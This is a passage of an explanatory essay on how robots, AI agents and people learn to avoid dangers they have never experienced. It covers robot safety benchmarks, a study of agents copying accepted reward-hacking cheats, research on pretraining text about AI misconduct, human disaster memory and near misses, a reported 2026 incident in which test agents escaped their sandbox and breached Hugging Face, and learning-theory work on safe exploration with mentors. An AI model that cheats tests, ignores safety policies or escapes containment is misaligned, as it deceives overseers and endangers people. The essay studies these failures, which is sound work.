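Newer tests also come closer to measuring how a robot's model acts. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when uncertain. A further version, released in November 2026, tests whether people can trick a robot's model into unsafe behaviour. Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of such attempts, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics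 Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). Even so, in the model card for its July model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work such as healthcare or transport.

### Recognising a danger and avoiding it

In *SafetyALFRED*, Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested in the same simulated kitchens whether models recognized hazards, such as a phone in a sink, and whether they dealt with them. They asked one copy of a model whether a scene contained a hazard. They gave another copy a household task, such as washing a knife, and required it to deal with any hazard before continuing.

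Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 92.5% of the hazards when it had an accurate written description of the scene, but dealt with only 60.1%. With camera images alone, the figures fell to 52.5% and 33.1%. With the description, the model recognised and dealt with every fire hazard, but it recognised 76.5% of the tripping hazards and dealt with only 11.8%. The researchers tested this model on only 100 examples, so the results for each type of hazard are rough.

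A smaller model, Qwen 3 VL 32B, chose the right next action 80.7% of the time when there was no hazard but dealt with only 19.7% of hazards, so poor planning in general does not explain the gap. In most of its errors, it continued the task as if the hazard were not there. When the researchers passed it a warning from a separate copy of itself, it dealt with 32.5% of hazards. With the warning, its success rate rose from 0.7% to 71.1% for misused appliances but fell from 71.2% to 43.7% for fires.

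*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) gave models longer household tasks, with an average of 12 possible hazards per scene. Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2% of unsafe actions when asked about them one at a time, but it also called 23% of safe actions unsafe. When it planned whole tasks, only 35.8% of its plans were both safe and successful.

Part of this gap arises because one mistake makes a whole plan unsafe. A model that handled each of 12 hazards correctly 92% of the time would produce a completely safe plan only 37% of the time (0.92¹²). But at 99.2% per hazard, about 91% of plans would be safe, so the model was clearly not using all the information it had.

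The researchers then tried several kinds of help. The guidelines were general warnings about the hazards in the test, and the examples were two similar tasks with plans that avoided the hazards. In the last condition, the model also checked its plan for hazards and revised it. The table gives the percentage of plans that were both safe and successful.

| Model | No help | Guidelines | Examples | Both | Both, with a check |
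|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.8 | 67.5 | 58.0 | 76.1 | 78.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.9 | 44.9 | 48.6 | 53.5 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 16.1 | 18.5 | 39.5 | 37.0 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9 | 12.8 | 23.5 | 26.8 | 29.2 |

Guidelines nearly doubled Gemini's score but hardly helped the two weaker models, which gained much more from the examples. An example shows someone applying a warning, so the model has less to work out about where it applies. This suggests demonstrations remain useful even for machines that can understand warnings, especially small models that fit on a robot.

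Newer models can be much safer but do not always follow written rules. In *LEASH* (2026), language models controlled robots under a written safety policy. On a real robot, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and two GPT-6 models (Astra and 6.1 Sol) each succeeded safely in 11 of 13 runs and caused no harm in any. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because a model that caused harm in one run in five would still have about a 5% chance of causing none in 13 runs. In simulation, Gemini 4 Argon sometimes appeared to ignore the policy. Grok 4.7 caused harm in 38% of its runs on the real robot, partly because its movements were unstable, which better knowledge of danger would not fix.

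Models also put the task first in other tests. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes agents that pushed obstacles aside in most attempts after being told to avoid them. Models are also inconsistent about refusing harmful orders. In *Inspect Robots* (2026), several current models refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped doll. But *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes another test in which GPT-6 Astra carried out all five harmful tasks that researchers tried on a real robot arm.

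Models that turn images and instructions directly into movements seem to need training on the dangers themselves. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) tested such models in scenes where the safe response was to stay still, and nearly all of them moved nearly every time. Training one of them on injury-prevention examples cut its rate of unsafe movement from 98.9% to 9.7%. But a robot that never moved would get a perfect score on this test, so the result doesn't show that the model learned to tell dangerous scenes from safe ones.

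### Notes on past failures

Language-model agents can also write warnings for themselves. In Reflexion, a method from 2023, an agent that fails at a task writes a short note about what went wrong and reads it before the next attempt. The note is stored outside the network, so later training cannot erase it the way it erased the earlier game-playing agents' knowledge of disasters. But the agent still has to fail first, and its notes are mainly useful for retrying the same task.

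*ReasoningBank* (2025) describes a memory that turns past attempts into general strategies for new tasks. On a set of online shopping tasks, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 46.5 with lessons from successes alone and 49.7 with lessons from failures as well. The gain is small, but other memory designs in the comparison did not make good use of failures.

The agent may also misjudge which attempts failed. According to *Routed Continual Learning* (2026), the model in ReasoningBank labels each attempt a success or a failure using the request and the record of what it did, without seeing the true score. If half of 100 attempts succeed and the model labels 80% of each kind correctly, it labels 40 successes and 10 failures as successes. One in five of its "successful" strategies then comes from a failed attempt.

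A lesson can also be too broad. A robot that drops a wet glass may record that it cannot carry glassware, and then never learn that it can carry dry glasses. *Teach and Grow* (2026) proposes keeping a robot's lessons as explicit records so that a person can find and correct an overgeneralised rule. Such a rule would be much easier to find and correct than a lesson spread across the weights of a neural network. If someone reads the records, it would also be easier to correct than a phobia.

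### When a record of cheating teaches cheating

Agents that share their records can learn from each other's mistakes, but they can also learn how to make them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming problems in which one automatic test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Agents were told not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents that cheated wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

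In teams, agents could open a file containing their teammates' earlier code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. These results come from several experiments with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater | 68% |
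| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The audit result is the closest parallel to learning from another's punishment. The agents could see that a teammate had cheated and been penalised, yet most of them still copied the cheat. The penalty may have had little effect because it was only a line of text and the agents had never been penalised themselves.

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, and the evidence for this is fairly strong. After reading only that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. Agents may also learn the method from a teammate's code, which shows how to pass the test even when the cheat is rejected. This would explain why rejection did not stop the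 copying. Honest failures had a similar but weaker effect. Of the agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those with an empty record.

Warnings worked much better when they came before the system accepted the cheat. After an honest teammate named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents used a cheat with no label, while 82% used one marked as accepted. In another experiment with an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two.

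The cheating could also carry over to a new problem. Of agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. But among new agents that took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect depended on continuing the same conversation.

In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the code of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Three rounds after the first agents copied the planted cheat, 30% of agents were cheating when honest agents stayed silent, and 12% when honest agents posted warnings. All the agents then followed the rule on a second problem, so the cheating did not always last.

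Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in another 2026 study, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the setting may matter as much as the model. The problems were unusual because no honest solution could pass. An agent with an honest way to succeed might be less likely to copy a cheat.

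Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and checking whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record stops them from spreading. But other agents could then no longer learn from those mistakes. A record that described the fault without including the working code might still let them learn, but these experiments did not test one.

### Training texts about bad AI behaviour

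A similar problem can arise long before agents work together, while a language model is learning to predict text. In Yang and colleagues' grid world, a sentence about lava became a penalty for the agent to avoid, but a sentence about an AI system deceiving its users has no such fixed role in a language model's training. Even if the author meant it as a warning, the model learns to predict it, and may learn from it that deception is how AI systems behave.

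In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI behaviour. More text about AI behaving badly made the models behave badly more often, while more text about well-behaved AI cut their score for bad behaviour from 45% to 9%. Later training to make the models helpful and safe weakened both effects but did not remove them. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the effects may differ in the largest models.

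Despite these results, developers may have reason to keep some descriptions of bad behaviour in training data. Kenneth Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that including some toxic forum posts in a model's early training made it easier to suppress toxic language afterwards, apparently because the model had learned to represent toxicity more distinctly. The study concerned offensive language, not misconduct by AI, but it suggests that a model may need some examples of bad behaviour to recognise it. The injury-prevention examples for robots, which also helped, paired each danger with the right response. Descriptions of misconduct may likewise be more useful in training if they also show what the AI should have done.

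## Human warnings of disasters not yet lived through, 2002–2026

People also have to prepare for dangers they know only from descriptions, including some that have never hurt anyone. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He argued that trial and error cannot work for such risks because nobody could learn from the error. People's attitudes to danger come mostly from encounters with wild animals, poisonous food, car crashes, epidemics and wars, which have happened many times and left survivors. Bostrom thought people's shared fear was therefore probably out of proportion to the largest dangers.

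People can sometimes judge a new danger by finding something similar that has already happened. Bostrom discusses the worry that a particle accelerator might create a small black hole or start a chain of events that destroys all matter. A reassuring reply is that cosmic rays already collide at much higher energy densities. This resembles learning that something is safe from a demonstrator who stays calm around it. The reply works only if energy density is what makes a collision dangerous, and Bostrom points out that other factors might matter too.

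### Hearing the odds and sampling them

How much people fear a rare danger depends partly on how they learn about it. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students choices between gambles. One choice was between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, so the certain loss is slightly better.

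Some students read these odds. Others saw only two buttons, and could press each as often as they liked to see the outcomes before choosing one for real. Of those who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who pressed the buttons. People tended to choose as if a rare event were more likely than it was when they read about it, and less likely than it was when they learned about it by sampling.

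Small samples explain much of this. Students typically pressed each button about seven times, and the chance of never seeing a loss with a 10% probability in seven tries is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. A student who never saw the loss would have thought one button lost 3 points and the other lost nothing. Across the study's six problems, 78% of samplers saw the rare event less often than its true odds would suggest.

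*Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes a dispute over whether unrepresentative samples explain the whole gap. A 2018 meta-analysis by Dirk Wulff and colleagues found that such samples were the largest cause, but a gap remained even when people's samples matched the true odds.

Hertwig and colleagues suggest that this could lead doctors and parents to disagree about vaccines. A parent reads that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a certain vaccination. A doctor has the same statistics but also remembers hundreds of vaccinated children who were fine.

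Experience can also weaken the effect of a warning that people have already accepted. In a later experiment, people knew the odds and chose repeatedly between losing 1 for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. They preferred the certain loss at first, but switched to the gamble after seeing the results of fewer than five rounds. The chance of five rounds without the large loss is about 77%, so most people would not have seen it by then.

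The worst loss in Hertwig's experiment was worth only 64 cents, and people may treat a threat to their lives differently. But the problem of small samples is most extreme for human extinction, because anyone who looks back will find that it has never happened, however likely it was. Descriptions, by contrast, can make people too fearful, especially when the message becomes more alarming as people pass it on.

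### The story that sent Simeulue uphill

On 26 December 2004, a magnitude 9.3 earthquake off Sumatra caused a tsunami that crossed the Indian Ocean. The tsunami killed seven of the 78,128 people on the Indonesian island of Simeulue, whose northern tip was 40 km from the epicentre.

For *Smong* (2006), McAdoo, Dengler and colleagues visited the island three times to find out why. In Langi, the village closest to the epicentre, people had eight minutes after the shaking to reach high ground. The wave came ashore 10 to 15 metres above sea level and left only the concrete foundations of the houses. None of the roughly 800 villagers died. An official warning that took 15 minutes to issue would have come too late.

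The islanders ran because of a story about a tsunami in 1907. According to legend, the tsunami killed up to 70% of the population and left bodies in the tops of coconut trees. Every survivor that McAdoo and colleagues interviewed knew a version of the story. The islanders call such a wave *smong*, and the story includes an instruction to run to the hills if the ground shakes strongly for more than about a minute.

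The Earth Observatory of Singapore's *The Legend that Saves Lives* adds that the islanders had merged two earthquakes from 1907 into one, and that the legend has a second cue, the sea drawing back. So nearly a century of retelling had muddled the history but preserved the cue and the action.

McAdoo and colleagues compared Simeulue with Jantang, a community of about 10,000 on the Sumatran mainland. By some reports, well over half its people died, although the first wave arrived 20 minutes after the shaking stopped. The four survivors they interviewed there had not connected earthquakes with tsunamis. Many people heard bangs from the direction of the sea and took them for gunfire between the army and separatist rebels, which they usually responded to by staying indoors.

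The comparison isn't entirely fair, because rebels were known to use the hills near Jantang, and even people who recognised the danger might have hesitated to go there. Simeulue also had high ground close to the coast. But lack of time cannot explain the difference, since people in Langi had less than half as much time.

Most of the people who escaped the 2004 tsunami on Simeulue had never seen one, but they knew the story of the tsunami that struck the island in 1907. The two disasters had the same cause, warning sign and remedy. People also lost little by running if no wave came, so they could follow the story's advice after every long earthquake.

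### How long people remembered floods

Simeulue became famous because its story worked, and places where a similar story died out are harder to notice. Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, avoided this problem by studying a whole region. They examined 1,293 towns and villages in what is now the Czech Republic, founded in the decades before and after seven extreme floods on the Vltava between 1118 and 1845, and measured how high each stood above the nearest watercourse.

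In the 25 years after a flood, people founded new settlements higher above the water than before. In the next 25 years, they built about as low as they had before the flood. Fanta and colleagues conclude that the memory of a flood depended on living witnesses and faded within two generations. The seven floods came at least 61 years apart, so the extra caution had always worn off before the next one.

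The researchers accept that people may have remembered the floods and still chosen to live near the water because they needed it every day. Two other results complicate the case. The rest of the country, meant as a comparison, showed an even larger rise after the floods, perhaps because many of the same floods struck there too. Among the 252 settlements in valleys with mapped flood zones, the share inside a zone did not differ significantly overall between the periods before and after a flood, although the two shares followed different trends over the centuries.

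The lesson of the Czech floods may have faded sooner than that of the 1907 tsunami because it took more effort to follow. Villagers on high ground have to fetch water uphill every day, while islanders have to run only when the ground shakes. The settlers also had no simple rule to follow, since nobody had recorded exactly how far the water would reach. A lack of resemblance to earlier disasters cannot explain the difference, because the Czech floods resembled their precedents about as closely as the 2004 tsunami resembled that of 1907.

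Ignoring the warning also usually did no harm. If an extreme flood has a 1% chance of happening each year, someone who builds by the river has a 78% chance of seeing none in 25 years. Their children would then grow up hearing a grandparent's warning but never seeing such a flood.

### Near misses that make people bolder

People can draw the same false comfort from an event that nearly killed them. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied near misses, events in which chance helped prevent a failure. Their main example is the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003 after a piece of foam damaged its wing during launch. Foam had regularly struck earlier shuttles. In a summary for *Management Insights* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley write that NASA's engineers and managers appeared to see less risk in the foam with each successful mission.

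In the first experiment, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not.

Some loss of fear after a near miss is reasonable. Suppose an engineer thinks the chance that a foam strike destroys a shuttle is either one in ten or one in a hundred, and considers the two equally likely. After ten harmless strikes, the probability that the chance is one in ten falls from 50% to about 28%. But Dillon and Tinsley found that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the odds, so such a calculation does not fully explain their boldness.

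The details of a near miss can change its effect. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a study by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin in which people underestimated later dangers if they saw a near miss as a disaster that had not occurred. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, tested this with a hurricane threat. People who heard that an earlier storm had passed without harm were less likely to protect themselves than people who heard nothing about earlier storms. People who heard about a near miss with an obvious bad consequence did not become less careful.

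People can draw the wrong lesson from a near miss because they see no harm, even when it shares its place, cause and cue with the coming disaster. The effect is rather like that in Mineka and Cook's experiments, where watching calm monkeys kept others from learning to fear snakes. Tinsley writes that organisations often fail to learn from near misses, partly because of bad leadership but also for more basic psychological reasons.

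### Would AI give a warning?

Researchers disagree about whether people could learn from smaller AI failures in time to prevent a catastrophic one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humanity will get only one attempt to control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, because a failure would kill everyone. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, they add that such an AI would not make a clumsy mistake that let people shut it down at the last moment, so a disaster that served as a warning would almost certainly come from a much less capable AI.

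Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect people to trust an AI system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. A badly flawed system would then fail early, while people could still recover and correct the problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on how much the early failures would have in common with the late one. It works well for an AI that misunderstands its instructions, since that AI would misunderstand small ones too, but less well for one that behaves properly while people can still stop it and turns on them later. Such an AI would pass every early test, and its good record would make people trust it more, just as the safe shuttle flights reassured NASA. This objection assumes that an AI could acquire such abilities and intentions without revealing them first,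 which Narayanan and Kapoor consider very speculative.

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* describes a possible warning from July 2026. OpenAI's agents were working on a hacking exercise in a test environment that should have kept them off the internet. They escaped through a previously unknown security flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they reached internal datasets and credentials.

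OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot for us and the world", according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. The company promised stricter isolation of test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of its models' written reasoning.

This supports Narayanan and Kapoor in one respect, because the failure was survivable and led the company to announce specific changes. But OpenAI had earlier warnings. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. These signs resemble the foam strikes because OpenAI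 carried on after them and took major action only after its agents had broken into another company.

The break-in could also have been much worse. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed, and that every destructive command they sent to the company's cloud services was a simulated run. A Hugging Face employee concluded that the AI "wasn't trying to break things". That is somewhat reassuring about these agents, but it also makes the incident easier to dismiss, like a hurricane that left no damage.

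The break-in probably shares part of its cause with the disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. The agents pursued a goal in ways their developers did not want, and The Next Web reports that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. But the two may not share a remedy. Better isolation and monitoring should help against agents that people can detect and stop, but a superintelligence might defeat both. Likewise, the story saved the villagers of Langi because they could climb to 30 metres, at least twice the height of the wave, but it would not have saved them from a wave higher than the hills.

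People also disagree about what counts as a warning. The writer Gwern argues that the term "warning shot" is circular in practice, because people who say they are waiting for one mean an event that will convince them. If an event doesn't convince them, they don't call it a warning shot and can keep waiting.

One option is to decide beforehand which event will trigger which action, as the islanders did. An AI developer could make it a rule to stop all testing as soon as a model reaches the internet without permission. Under that rule, OpenAI might have stopped in late May, several weeks before the break-in. But the rule would not protect against an AI that didn't trigger it until people could no longer stop the AI.

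## Learning theory for harms that allow no second try, 2019–2026

A rule that halts testing at the first warning sign cannot help if no sign comes. Researchers can state this problem precisely using learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can infer from data. Even a huge record of other people's experience can leave a learner unable to tell whether an untried action is deadly. Since 2019, researchers have also proved that a learner can avoid such dangers under certain assumptions.

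### Two worlds with the same history

Two hypothetical worlds differ only in that action X is harmless in world A and fatal in world B. A learner has a record, D, of what many others did and what happened to them, but none of them tried X.

Every entry in the record is either a choice or a result. The results are equally likely in both worlds, because the worlds respond identically to every action except X. The choices are also equally likely in both, provided that people based them only on earlier entries. Multiplying all these probabilities together gives P(D | A) = P(D | B). By Bayes' rule,

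P(B | D) / P(A | D) = [P(B) / P(A)] × [P(D | B) / P(D | A)] = P(B) / P(A)

A learner who starts out believing there is a 1% chance that X is fatal will therefore still believe this after reading a million such records. A single recorded death from X would prove that X is fatal.

The condition about choices matters because if some people avoided X knowing it was fatal, their avoidance is more likely in world B and counts as evidence. An agent could learn about the lion on the bridge this way, from the detour of an expert who already knew about the lion.

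Programs that learn from stored data face the same limit. They must estimate the results of actions missing from the data, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the "central danger" of this approach. A safety critic trained on recorded failures can only extrapolate to an action unlike any in its records. According to *OSIL* (2026), an agent that learns from examples of bad behaviour may fail to avoid kinds that the examples leave out.

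Sometimes the learner has no option that it knows is safe. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions, a and b. In one world, a earns 1 point each time, while b leads to a trap, a state that the agent can never leave and that earns nothing. In the other world, the actions are swapped. An agent without other information has to guess its first move. Over 1,000 moves, choosing that move with equal odds loses 500 points on average in either world. Favouring one action increases the average loss in the world where that action leads to the trap.

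Being able to restart lets a learner recover from failures but does not prevent them. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) gives an example in which only one first move is safe and all the others end the attempt. If there are 100 moves and each is equally likely to be the safe one, a learner that never repeats a mistake fails 49.5 times on average before finding it. The paper proves that every method has a case in which its expected loss is at least the reward from 25 successful attempts. A newcomer can avoid some of these failures by using other learners' records, but only because those learners have already failed.

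### What it costs to try everything

An agent could keep exploring until it knew the best policy. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines the consequences of this approach. It studies agents that eventually act as well as possible from whatever situation they have reached, in any world whose probabilities a computer could calculate. This requirement is weak, since even an agent in a trap meets it once no action would help.

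They proved that such an agent is certain either to destroy itself or to lose the ability to do so. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world that lost this ability would lose many others too.

The proof again uses worlds with the same history. Suppose the agent tries some sequence of actions ten times and then never again. In one of these worlds, an eleventh try would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent would miss that reward, so it would not be optimal in every world. To be optimal in all of them, it must keep trying every sequence that it repeatedly has the chance to try. If one such sequence has some fixed chance of destroying the agent each time, it eventually will.

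The proof assumes that the real world does not offer nearly maximal reward forever, but the result holds for all existing agents of this kind without that assumption. As a child, one of the researchers wondered whether jumping from high enough would make it possible to fly, but never tried it.

An agent that relies on a prior belief can decide to stop exploring. In another of their examples, a safe action always earns 0.5, while an uncertain one earns 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards. The agent initially gives a 50% chance that the uncertain action will always earn 0. Trying it at the start raises the agent's expected score from 0.5 to about 0.59. But after a failed try at step 100, the agent is about 99% sure that the action will always earn 0. Another try would be worth at most 0.46, so it stops. A prior can therefore protect an agent, but by the two-worlds argument, records without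 the dangerous action cannot correct a prior that is too optimistic about it.

### Pessimism with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent with adjustable caution. It keeps a list of possible worlds and updates their probabilities from experience. It then selects the most probable worlds until their combined probability exceeds a set level, β, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across them.

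Suppose β is 0.95, and the agent assigns a 90% probability to a world where X is harmless and 10% to one where it is fatal. The harmless world alone falls short of 95%, so the agent must also consider the fatal one, and it avoids X. If the fatal world had only a 3% probability, the harmless one alone would pass 95%, and the agent would ignore the danger.

Such an agent would rarely explore, so a mentor, who could be a person, sometimes chooses actions for it. At each step, the agent randomly draws a possible world and a guess about the mentor's policy, favoring more probable ones. It lets the mentor choose if that policy would beat the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero.

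The main safety theorem applies to an event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of disaster. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / w

the agent never causes E for the first time, although the mentor might. Here w is the probability the agent initially gives to an imaginary world that is identical to the real one until E happens, after which all rewards are zero.

The theorem assumes that the agent's list includes the real world and every other world that a computer could simulate within certain limits on time and memory. A computer must also be able to recognise E within related limits, though nobody has to tell the agent what E is. The researchers also assume that real rewards stay above some positive minimum, so that the agent does not keep calling the mentor forever.

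The proof uses the two-worlds argument to show how the agent avoids causing E. In the imaginary world, causing E is worth nothing. Until E happens, this world fits the agent's experience exactly as well as the real one, so experience cannot make it less probable relative to the real one. If β is high enough, the agent always has to consider the imaginary world, so it chooses another action or calls the mentor.

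The required caution can be extreme. If w is one in a million, β must be 0.99999999 for the guarantee to reach 99%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make all the choices at first, which could greatly increase the probability the agent gives to the real world.

They also proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. It can earn more, for example when the mentor flips a coin between actions worth 1 and 0.5, because the agent comes to choose the better action more than half the time. But the calculations are impractical unless the list of possible worlds is very simple.

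*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplified the design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a large loss, −L, possible. Once it is used to high rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and much to lose. If an action has probability p of bringing −L forever, its value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. A mentor takes over when the agent's best available value falls to −1 or below. With L at 999, this happens by the time p reaches 0.2% for every available action.

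Mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from them. The chance of this starting is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent will not cause E before a mentor does if

L ≥ 2^(K + C)

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant. Each extra bit needed to describe a danger therefore doubles the L that guarantees protection. This agent also can't run on a real computer, although the researchers hope that neural networks could approximate it.

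### Delegating where there are traps

Kosoy's agent can delegate any action to an adviser. The adviser must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action, but it can otherwise be quite poor at the task.

The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing a possible world and how the adviser would behave in it. It picks one at random according to their probabilities and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action must be safe, because the adviser avoids traps. Otherwise the agent delegates to the adviser and watches. In the example with the swapped actions, it delegates its first move, sees the adviser choose a, and can conclude that b leads to the trap.

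Apart from constants, Kosoy's limit on the total loss grows as H^(3/4) and the limit on the number of delegations grows as H^(1/4), where H is roughly how many steps ahead the agent plans. If H becomes 16 times as large, the limit on delegations doubles and the limit on total loss becomes 8 times as large, so the limit on average loss per step halves. However, the constants grow quickly with the number of hypotheses, and the proof covers only worlds with a finite number of states, whereas a real robot rarely sees exactly the same situation twice.

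### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied an agent that can meet endless new situations and does not need a list of possible worlds. They judged it by its chance of avoiding catastrophe over its whole run. This standard is demanding because an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a catastrophe.

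Their agent relies on similar situations carrying similar dangers. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on X-rays, which probably indicate similar risks of cancer. In symbols, the assumption is

added risk ≤ L × distance

The distance measures how different two situations are. The added risk is the extra chance of catastrophe when the agent reuses the mentor's answer for one situation in the other, and L is now a constant that limits how fast this risk can grow with distance. Suppose L is 0.02 per millimetre and a doctor has said that a 3 mm spot needs no treatment. Following that advice for a 3.1 mm spot adds at most 0.002 to the chance of catastrophe. For an 8 mm spot, the limit is 0.1, so the agent should ask again.

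If size is the only measurement and the danger jumps just above 3 mm, the assumption fails. The researchers reply that, under a better description, spots on either side of the jump would be very different. That is true, but a distance measure that separates them already contains some of the knowledge about the danger that the agent needs.

The agent first uses an ordinary learning method to predict which action the mentor would choose. It then finds the most similar earlier situation in which it asked the mentor and the mentor chose that action. If the two situations are similar enough, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

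Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that a mentor and the similarity assumption are not enough to prevent catastrophe in the worst case. An agent that asks for help on an ever smaller share of steps is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. In their construction, situations fall into many small regions, and knowing the right action in one region doesn't help the agent choose in the next. Suppose there are 10,000 regions on a line of length 1, and L is 1. An agent that has asked in only a few regions guesses wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess adds only about 1 in 40,000 to the risk on average, but after half a million wrong guesses, the chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 4 in a million.

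The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class of rules that is simple enough for ordinary learning methods. Its extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks then both approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows. In the 2025 paper, the limits on both shrink roughly in proportion to

T^(−1/(2n + 2))

where n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. For a million steps, this factor is about 0.03 with one measurement and 0.53 with ten. The guarantee therefore becomes useful only very slowly when situations are complicated.

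The 2025 paper also shows that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, even if some actions are irreversible and the agent can never restart. But the agent needs a perfect way to measure how unfamiliar a situation is, and building one remains an open problem.

### Accidents nobody has had

Engineers can also try to simulate the missing experience. Waymo (2026) announced a world model, a neural network that generates realistic driving scenes, including rare events such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. According to TTNews, a Waymo spokeswoman said that the data companies collect on the road limit traditional simulators, whereas the new model can simulate situations that Waymo's cars have never observed. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate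 driving scenarios* reports that the company's software has driven nearly 200 million miles autonomously on real roads and billions in simulation.

A simulator can correctly predict an accident that has never happened by combining things it has learned separately. For example, the highest speed at which a car can take a flat bend without skidding is about

v = √(f × g × r)

where f is the grip of the tyres on the road, g is the acceleration due to gravity and r is the radius of the bend. With a radius of 50 metres, the limit is about 67 km/h on a dry road (f = 0.7) and 25 km/h on ice (f = 0.1). A simulator that has learned this relationship and the grip of ice can predict a skid on a bend where nobody has ever crashed.

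Suppose volcanic ash covers the bend and the training data give no way to tell how tyres grip ash. A simulator that sets f to 0.7 and one that sets it to 0.1 then fit the data equally well. Running either a billion times cannot show which is right, because the results depend only on the data and assumptions already built into it. Realistic images don't help either, since a scene can look convincing with the wrong grip. Kosoy warns that training in simulation may be unreliable where the simulator misses some of the physical world's complexity.

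Imagined accidents are still useful for deciding what to investigate. If the car skids in simulated ash, engineers can keep it away from ash or drag a tyre across real ash to measure the grip. That test endangers nobody, and it can distinguish the two simulators because the same physics governs the tyre and the car. But if the simulated car drives through safely, engineers still need the measurement before they trust the car on a real road.

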